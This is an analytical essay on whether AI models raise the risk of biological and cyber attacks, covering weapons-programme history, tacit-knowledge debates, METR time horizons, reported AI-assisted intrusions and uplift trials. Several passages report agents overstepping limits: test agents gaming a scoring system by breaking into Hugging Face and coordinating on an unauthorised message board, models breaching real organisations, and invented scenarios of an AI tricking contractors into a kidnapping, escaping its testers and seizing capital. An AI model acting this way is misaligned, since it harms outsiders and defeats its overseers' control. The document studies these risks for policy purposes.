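Another Soviet institute was asked to produce a weapon and received 400 pages of documentation and a sample from the team that had developed it. Its staff tried for two years and failed. The original developers then joined them, but production still took another three years. The resulting weapon differed from the original because they had to adapt the process to the new site.

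The case is strong evidence that good instructions are not enough. But an operator can tell a language model what went wrong and ask what to try next, which a 400-page document does not allow. The model still cannot stand at the bench, as a visiting expert can, and notice a mistake that the operator does not know he is making. The institute needed three further years, which suggests that even excellent advice has limits.

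Organisation mattered as much as skill. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and includes its author's response. One reviewer, Alex Spelling, points to rivalries between services in the American programme and falsified results in the Soviet one. Both programmes eventually produced weapons, while those of Iraq and South Africa did not.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Nielsen cites, failed to make an effective biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that its money, organisation and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are. But the people who worked on its biological weapons had almost no relevant training. The cult tried several agents and had to start again each time it switched, because experience with one microorganism helps little with another.

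Aum is an imperfect example of the general claim, however. The cult killed people with a chemical weapon despite its poor organisation and strange beliefs. Its record suggests that its members found biology especially difficult, not that groups of this kind always fail.

Secrecy made every programme harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme. A scientist who is stuck cannot ask a colleague for help if he does not know the colleague exists. Leaders also choose people they trust over people who know the subject. In the interview, she recalls that Iraq replaced competent staff with loyal ones, and that a dentist once ran one of South Africa's facilities.

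AI could weaken this obstacle more than the others. A lone operator can question a model without revealing his plans to another person. But he still has to recognise a bad answer, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that people without training can do so. She thinks analysts should always assess a technology together with its user. Libya, for example, bought nuclear equipment and bomb designs on the black market but had no one who could use them, and the equipment was still in its crates when outsiders found it.

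Some of her doubts about AI are now dated. She described ChatGPT inventing quotations, and she doubted that a machine could take over the judgements that experienced laboratory workers make by eye. o3's later result on a virology troubleshooting test makes it harder to dismiss models as mere sources of textbook facts, although passing a test is easier than rescuing a failed experiment.

The historical record has other limits. It covers few programmes, and the interviewer worried that the next group might simply have a better manager. Eden, who introduces the reviews, also asks whether the book's claims will hold as the tools of biology improve. Predicting failure because earlier attempts failed is base-rate reasoning, which AI Futures Project writers criticise with an example from March 2020. That month, the economist Tyler Cowen described "base-raters" who doubted the worst forecasts about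 COVID-19 because most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The base-raters were wrong, but plenty of frightening forecasts have also failed, so the example shows only that a base rate can mislead when conditions are changing fast.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim that attackers are bound to fail. When another reviewer asked why governments should not let hostile groups waste their resources on weapons that seem out of reach, she rejected the idea in her response to Eden and colleagues, because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

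### How much of the skill is basic

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think that people have drawn too much comfort from this history. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They rank these abilities by how long a person takes to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure in order and on time, or spotting a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions, or diagnosing a failure that nobody has written about, can take years.

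Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement at the top of this scale is a real barrier for novices, but they dispute that an attacker needs it. They say the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, which are well documented and leave room for mistakes. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including schoolchildren, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

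These numbers show that basic laboratory skill is common, but they are weaker evidence of what a novice could do alone. Biology graduates have had years of teaching, and student teams usually have mentors who correct them. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim about the simplest path, because spelling out that path would publish the hazard. The laboratory trial of novices with mid-2025 models is relevant to how quickly beginners can learn such work.

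The two sides also use different standards. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, which excludes highly localised contamination. Iraq tried and failed to develop, produce and deliver such a weapon. Jia and colleagues discuss the least demanding way to cause harm with biology. Both could be right, because an attacker might manage that and still be far from matching what the Soviet programme achieved.

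### The chance of success at each stage

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley noticed that experts changed their minds when they went through the work step by step. When she asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe each stage. At every stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, obtain or find a specialist to do, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple.

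The earlier calculation, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, accounts for what he had overlooked. The table repeats it with new invented values and treats planning and persistence as one stage. The last column shows how many times higher the overall chance would be if an attacker had perfect help with that stage alone.

| Stage | Chance of success | Greatest possible gain from help with this stage alone |
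|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.2 | 5 times |
| Planning and persistence | 0.3 | 3.3 times |
| Materials | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Manual skill | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Avoiding detection | 0.5 | 2 times |

The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 15 in 10,000, although no single stage has less than a 10% chance. Raising the knowledge term from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the overall chance by four, to 0.006. But suppose the attacker could already find nearly everything he needed in a library or online, so that the knowledge term was 0.9. Even a perfect adviser could then raise it only to 1, which would multiply the overall chance by about 1.11.

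The claim that knowledge was seldom the obstacle can therefore mean that the knowledge term was already high, or that the other terms were low. Only a high knowledge term limits how many times more likely a model can make success. If manual skill is 0.1 or even 0.01, raising knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8 still makes success four times as likely, though it remains rare. The failed weapons programmes mostly show that the other terms were low. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the internet is that the knowledge term was high, which is plausible for a trained biologist but less so for a novice, who may have access to every relevant paper and still not know which ones matter.

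The dispute about tacit knowledge also affects how much a gain in knowledge raises the chance of success. If Jia and colleagues are right and the manual skill term for the simplest path is closer to 0.5, the model's help raises the overall chance from 0.0075 to 0.03. The risk ratio is still 4, but the model adds 225 successes per 10,000 attempts instead of 45.

The product can overstate or understate a model's help because the stages are not independent. People who know a lot about biology usually have practical experience too. Suppose that 10 out of 100 would-be attackers are trained, with a 0.9 chance of having the knowledge and a 0.8 chance of having the manual skill. The other 90 have chances of 0.1 and 0.02. The averages are close to the 0.2 and 0.1 in the table. But if a model raises the untrained people's chance of having the knowledge to 0.8, the average chance of passing both stages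 rises only from 0.074 to 0.086, about 17%, because most of the people who gain the knowledge would still fail in the laboratory.

If the model can also teach the untrained people the practical work, raising their manual skill from 0.02 to 0.2, the average chance of passing both stages is 0.216, nearly three times the original figure. In this example, whether a written adviser can teach a beginner manual skill matters much more than how many facts it knows.

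The calculation also leaves out any increase in the number of people who try. Someone unwilling to spend a month reading scientific papers might well spend an evening with a chatbot. Suppose 100 people would make an attempt without a model, each with a 0.0015 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.15. If a model raises each person's chance to 0.006 and leads 200 more people to try, the expected number is 300 × 0.006 = 1.8, which is 12 times as high.

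Many of these extra people would probably give up at the first setback, and careless beginners are easier for the police to catch. Nobody has a good estimate of how many extra people there would be. Experiments cannot easily provide one, because researchers recruit their volunteers and so cannot observe who would have started without being asked.

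## The argument that the human operator is a temporary link

In the earlier calculations, every harmful project has a human operator who plans and persists while the model advises him. That described a 2023 chatbot fairly well. Since then developers have trained models to plan and persist too, and some researchers conclude that the human operator is only a temporary link. If they are right, people could be the main channel of danger for only a few years, even if nobody's intentions change.

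### Misuse after the first instruction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that draws on his work at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As long as AI is a tool, a person who misuses it has to do much of the harm himself. Once it is an agent, he misuses it by telling it to go off and do something alone. Ngo argues that what happens next looks identical in many ways to a case in which the system chose the harmful aim itself, "except for the very first bit".

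If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, copies the patient records and demands money, the security staff see the same traffic whether a gang gave the order or the agent came up with the idea itself while pursuing a badly specified goal. Either way they disconnect machines, restore files from backups and try to find out what the agent took.

Ngo thinks that AI companies' defences against misuse and misalignment also overlap. Developers monitor users' requests for signs of misuse and the model's actions for signs of misalignment, using much of the same equipment. A misaligned model might behave well until some signal completely changes its behaviour, and so might a model with a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted. A method that detects one may therefore detect the other.

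Ngo says it matters more to governments who the actors are than whether a human or a machine is in charge. Someone who fears that terrorists will make biological weapons may want to stop companies from releasing open models, while someone who fears armed forces may want those models released, because a state will have powerful AI anyway and open models help everyone else defend themselves. Likewise, a misaligned model on one remote server is a very different problem from the same model running throughout a major military. Ngo suggests that authorities think in terms of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, and that they often need not know who leads it.

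*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay, criticizes a similar distinction for a different reason. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Neither word fits someone who knowingly takes that risk, because "accident" suggests that the result was unforeseeable and "misuse" suggests a supervillain.

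The overlap Ngo describes between misuse and misalignment is real for monitoring, which supplies most of his examples. It is much weaker for training, because a model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully also serves a criminal better. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tension between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse, which could not exist if the two were the same problem.

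The first instruction also matters more to the police than to the hospital. A person has a motive, a bank account and a fear of prison, so the police can deter him beforehand or arrest him afterwards. Closing his account with an AI company ends his misuse of its model, whereas a model with a harmful aim of its own would still pursue that aim with the next customer. The idea of a coalition that grabs power also leaves out most ordinary crime, such as using an agent to empty pensioners' savings accounts.

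### Between an order and an accident

A writer on AI risk has invented four stories, set in 2028, that are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. In one, a financial firm gives a model money to trade with. The model has access to the firm's internal data, and some of the most profitable strategies it finds are illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. An employee looks over each day's trades, but the model's reasoning is opaque and he isn't expecting trouble. The firm has been negligent, though nobody there set out to break the law.

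In another scenario, a terrorist group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It asks an AI system to devise a plan and present it before carrying it out. The system decides that it cannot judge the plan without a trial run, so it tricks contractors into abducting a stranger. The group then decides that the idea is too risky, shuts the system down and erases the logs. The stranger stays locked in a rented room, and nobody knows where he is.

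The other two stories are more extreme. A laboratory's testers ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself, expecting it to fail, and it escapes. The builders of another system tell it to choose its own goals, and within months it controls most of the world's capital.

All four stories start with a human instruction, and none requires a machine to develop a will of its own. They differ in how far the result departs from what the person wanted. The kidnapping is both misuse and misalignment, because the group intended harm but not this harm. In the last two stories, a single sentence is the only basis for the system's enormous abilities, so they are poor guides to what will happen. The trading story requires little more than a capable system and a careless employer.

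### The limit set by working hours

An operator's role can matter less even while he remains involved. His working hours limit how many crimes he can commit, and a model that does more of the work raises that limit.

Suppose that breaking into an organisation's network and stealing its data takes 40 hours of skilled work. Someone who works a 40-hour week manages one intrusion a week. If a model does a share *s* of the work, the operator needs 40 × (1 − *s*) hours for each intrusion, and the number he can manage in a week is

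n = 40 / (40 × (1 − *s*)) = 1 / (1 − *s*).

| Share of the work the model does | Operator's hours per intrusion | Intrusions per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the operator's output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A small amount of unavoidable human work therefore strongly limits the number of attacks, and defenders gain a lot if they can make every attack require even an hour of it.

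The formula assumes that the model's work takes none of the operator's time, but in practice he has to check it. If he spends four hours per intrusion checking for false results, the 90% case needs eight hours instead of four, and he completes five intrusions instead of ten. The limit also applies to each person separately. An intelligence agency can get ten times one person's output by hiring ten people, so automation makes a bigger difference to a lone criminal than to a state.

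### How long a task a model can finish

The share of the work that a model can take over depends on how long it can keep working without losing track of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. It proposed measuring this ability by the time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

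METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete more than a hundred tasks, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With an invented *b* of 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Few employers would give an agent work that it completes one time in five, but a thief with plenty of possible victims might.

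| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | released September 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours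 were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR then found longer tasks and published its next update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the update puts the latest models' horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the 42 months from GPT-4 to Astra, the horizon grew almost 700 times, from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours, which is one doubling about every four and a half months. This calculation is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way. When it enlarged the set in January, its figure for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

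METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several readings of the chart. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent works alone, and agents are usually several times faster than humans at tasks they complete. The comparison also favours the model because the human baseline resembles a new employee who doesn't know the project. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the result, which is seldom true of office work. An operator also can't count on a second attempt to succeed where the first failed. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

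Models do worse when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two newer tests. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

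OpenAI's figures from its research staff suggest much shorter horizons in real work. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These figures put the 50% horizon closer to three hours than to a week. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the trend in its figures is also uncertain.

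Breaking into computers probably resembles METR's tests more than most office work does. A stolen password either works or it doesn't, and an intruder is as new to the victim's network as METR's contractors are to a project. Deciding which company is worth robbing, or when to stop before someone notices, still takes the kind of judgement that models lack. But many crimes consist of short tasks. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but a criminal who robs a thousand small firms only needs an agent that can handle one at a time. A model can therefore greatly increase crime well before it can carry out a project that lasts years.

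### Two intrusions in 2025

The best-documented evidence of how much an operator actually contributes comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally higher. The operator gave the agent written guidance on his preferred methods, but the agent helped decide which data to copy and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

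The operator attacked seventeen organisations in a month, or about four a week, so he spent about ten hours on each if he worked 40-hour weeks. If an unaided intrusion takes 40 hours, which is an invented figure, the model did about three quarters of the work. Nobody has published his real hours or how long he would have needed alone. Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do what might otherwise have taken a team.

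Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. By the working-hours formula, the human share works out to five to ten intrusions a week for each operator.

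People chose the targets, approved important steps such as moving from scouting to attack, and decided which data to keep. In one step that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. An operator who spent the longest time on both steps would need half an hour per victim, and so could cover 80 victims in a 40-hour week. If Anthropic's overall estimate is right, the other human work must have taken far longer.

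The model also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards such false results as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the attacks also failed. If "a handful" of successes means five, one attempt in six succeeded, and at that rate five to ten attempts a week would produce one or two successful intrusions.

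Outside experts have questioned how much the model did alone. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, finds the 90% figure hard to accept. She thinks that people supervised the critical decisions and that ordinary automation could have achieved similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considers many of the details plausible but the story probably overstated, since state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objects that Anthropic did not publish the technical traces others would need to look for the same attackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that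 Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and only Anthropic has seen the logs. It also profits from a reputation for building powerful models, although admitting that spies used one is an unlikely way to promote it. At the peak of the attack there were thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for a person to have typed each one. But a simple program can also send requests at that speed, so the rate doesn't show how many hours of skilled human labour the model replaced.

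Live Science reports that most of the experts thought the case important whether the model did 50% or 90% of the work. That may be true of the general danger, but an operator doubles his output if the model does 50% of the work and multiplies it by ten if it does 90%. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, gives a better reason to take the case seriously. He calls the attacks themselves trivial but says he was frightened by how much of their coordination the AI drove.

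Anthropic describes the November case as an escalation from the August one, in which people directed the operation much more closely. Two cases are not enough to establish a trend. The August operator was apparently a lone criminal and the November group was well funded and professional, so the difference may be due as much to the people as to the models. Anthropic's tests are better evidence that the models had changed. According to its summary of the campaign, they showed cyber abilities doubling in six months.

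### Attacks without a hostile user

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company although no malicious user had sent them. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents, which it believed it had isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

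*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) examined the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. A human operator who spent only five minutes directing each of the 700 would have needed about 58 hours, longer than the attack's first two days.

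On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that the company had set up incorrectly, some of them as early as April. The Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), adds that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

These attacks were not misuse, because neither company's staff wanted them. OpenAI's agents fit the definition of misalignment, because they pursued a score in a way their developers did not want. Anthropic's cases are less clear. They may be better described as *mistakes*, the separate category that Google DeepMind's researchers use for harm through ignorance, if the models took real organisations for part of the exercise. Like the trading story, both companies' incidents began with a legitimate task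 and ended with harm to outsiders. They also support Ngo on one point, since Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in before anyone had established whether a person was behind it.

Sceptics can reply that all of this happened in testing, where the companies had told the agents to hack something and had given them the tools and computing power to do it. An assistant that helps a customer with a spreadsheet has no such task, so the incidents give little basis for estimating how often ordinary assistants would attack anyone, or for predicting a wave of such attacks. The testing context is less reassuring about agents in general, because the harm fell on real organisations. Companies also test powerful models before they sell them, so one would expect such failures to appear first in testing.

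Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a blog essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, calls the failures of current models "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at its task or break a sensible rule to finish it, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fits this description, since the agents were after something that bore on their test. The incident is therefore much better evidence that agents can do serious damage while pursuing an assigned goal than that they have long-term plans of their own.

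The essay finds some hope in the idea, because if models don't share a hidden agenda, a developer can use one to watch another without expecting them to conspire. The 70,000 messages make this less reassuring, since they show hundreds of agents cooperating to break the rules. But those agents were all taking part in the same test, and none had the job of watching the others. The essay also accepts that bounded misalignment could cause extreme harm as companies and governments give agents more important work.

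Physical work is a stronger obstacle to removing the human operator. The same essay contrasts hacking, which is common, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which are very rare and require physical work as well as information. In a weapons project, an agent could take over much of the planning and persistence, but not the manual work. If an operator spends half his hours at a laboratory bench, an agent can at most double his output under the working-hours formula, however good it is at everything else.

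Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project, bought biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism. Its greater concern is that the practical difficulties that have stopped malicious people from succeeding may shrink. It adds that an agent with a broad research aim, outside tools and weak supervision might take a dangerous step that nobody requested.

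An agent can hire people to do physical work it can't do itself. The contractors in the kidnapping story thought they were arranging a birthday surprise. Unwitting helpers are a weakness in such a plan, though, because they can ask questions or go to the police. A supplier who checks his customers can also stop a project, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

### Three questions that divide the views

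The three views differ on whether knowledge is scarce. Nielsen expects powerful AI to put destructive knowledge within reach of many more people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the internet had largely done so already, at least for biological weapons. The 2025 intrusions do not settle this, because the GTG-1002 group relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, and the model seems to have contributed labour more than secret knowledge. Someone who thinks knowledge was never scarce can therefore still expect agents to increase crime.

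Researchers also disagree about whether advice is enough to make people capable. The weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied needed years of practice even with good documents, while Jia and colleagues think beginners can learn the basic laboratory skills in weeks. This question matters less each year for computer crime, because an agent can run the program it recommends, but in a laboratory somebody still has to turn the advice into a working experiment.

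The remaining disagreement is about how long people must supply the persistence. If METR's horizon of about 40 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, after five or six more doublings. From the three hours that OpenAI's internal figures suggest, the same pace would take almost three years, and METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months would take about five and a half years. Naam thinks even the fast benchmark trend is a poor guide to real work, and Ngo's argument does not depend on a date. None of these figures is an estimate of when a machine could do the laboratory work.

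## Weapons planning at a desk: what the controlled trials found

Researchers can test whether a model's advice makes people more capable than a search engine does. Volunteers answer hard biology questions or write a plan for a fictional attack. They don't make anything, so these trials measure knowledge and planning but not manual skill, which needs separate laboratory trials.

### How an uplift trial works

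Researchers recruit people with a known level of training and assign them, usually at random, to a group with only internet access or a group that also has a model. Random assignment keeps the most able people from clustering in one group. Everyone gets the same task, and experts grade the answers, ideally without knowing which group wrote them.

These trials define "novice" in different ways. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required volunteers planning a fictional biological attack to have passed at least one college course in a related subject but not finished a degree in it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Other researchers have used people with no science background, or biologists with doctorates who know nothing about weapons. None of these volunteers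 wants to hurt anyone, and most stop working when their paid hours end. A real attacker might be more persistent, or much less educated.

Anthropic argues that a model could help even someone who has a search engine, because the web is full of contradictory and misleading information and a website cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, which makes it harder to keep a trial's internet-only group away from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) told that group to use Google's plain list of web pages instead.

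Some trials score test questions with known answers, which are easy to mark but only distantly related to building a weapon. Others score whole plans against a rubric, which is closer to the real concern, but graders must estimate the chances that a plan would work when nobody will ever try it. A plan can also earn most of the marks and still fail because of one wrong step.

Refusals distort the results of both kinds of trial. If a model refuses to answer, the volunteer falls back on the web, and the trial measures the refusals rather than the model's knowledge. The result shows how much the public version would help an ordinary user today, but not what would happen if the safeguards failed. Developers therefore often give volunteers a version with the safeguards removed.

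The choice of which version to test matters most for open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But anyone can download Beam and retrain it, so a trial of the released version would show only the minimum help a determined attacker could get from it.

### Three early trials

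In 2023, Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students without scientific training to question chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them sensitive information, including advice on avoiding suppliers' checks. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it is unclear how much of this the students would have found with a search engine.

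In a 2024 study, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference in ratings between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

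With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect. If eight teams had a model and seven did not, for example, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is roughly the difference between a group of men averaging 175 cm in height and a group averaging 183 cm. The teams also used public models from the summer of 2023 and lost time when the models refused requests. The study is good evidence that those chatbots did not turn amateurs into competent planners, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

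OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also from 2024, was larger. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology, using research versions of the model with weaker refusals. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, so the experts' larger gains are only weak evidence that people who already know a subject get more out of a model.

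Expertise does not always protect people from a model's mistakes. In a small trial in 2025, Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of releasing mirror bacteria, a subject that was new to them. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without one, though again the difference was not significant. Some believed things the model had made up.

### Anthropic's trials and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

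Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a published trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in 2024. Anthropic's trial tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

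The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the model. Anthropic reported the ratio as 2.53. It had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and it judged 2.53 too close to that limit.

The comparison with 2.8 is uncertain because each score had a margin of error of 13 points either way. If the true scores were 38% and 50%, the ratio would be only 1.3, and if they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the internet-only group does, so the same model would look safer if that group were stronger. If that group scored 36% or more, even perfect plans from the other group could not push the ratio above 2.8, and the trial could never trigger the alarm.

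Anthropic released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the previous level. It designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons that could kill on a large scale. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 was such a model. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

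Other tests supported that caution. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that experts who tested Opus 4 saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But the model made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". A planner could therefore more than double his marks with the model's help and still not have a plan that worked.

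Anthropic's later trials used people with more training. PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a virology task as those with only the internet. This ratio is not comparable to the higher one for Opus 4, because the task was different and trained people start from a higher score.

Anthropic again recruited biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons for its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in 2026. Published accounts of the scores differ. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of reader's notes on the model's system card, gives an average of 0.27 out of 1 for the internet-only group and 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Another account gives 0.37 and 0.64. The ratio is about 2.5 in the first account and about 1.7 in the second, perhaps because they describe different groups in the trial. In both accounts, people who already knew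 a lot of biology scored much higher with the model.

Graders also counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to stop a procedure from working. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Because people did better with the older Opus model than with its successor, some of the variation probably comes from chance or from the volunteers rather than from the models.

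The failure counts may be more informative than the average scores. If critical failures occur independently and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare mistakes, the chance that a protocol has none is e^−*m*, where *m* is the average number. That chance is about 1 in 740 with an average of 6.6 failures and about 1 in 74 with an average of 4.3. This modest fall in the average would make a flawless protocol ten times as likely, though still rare. Real failures probably cluster in the work of the weakest volunteers, which would make flawless protocols less rare than these figures suggest.

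A separate trial asked participants to plan a biological catastrophe. *CB Threat Models* reports that no participant wrote a plan that expert graders considered both highly improved by the model and credibly executable. It also reports that Mythos Preview preferred complicated approaches to practical ones and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, weaknesses that would matter to an operator.

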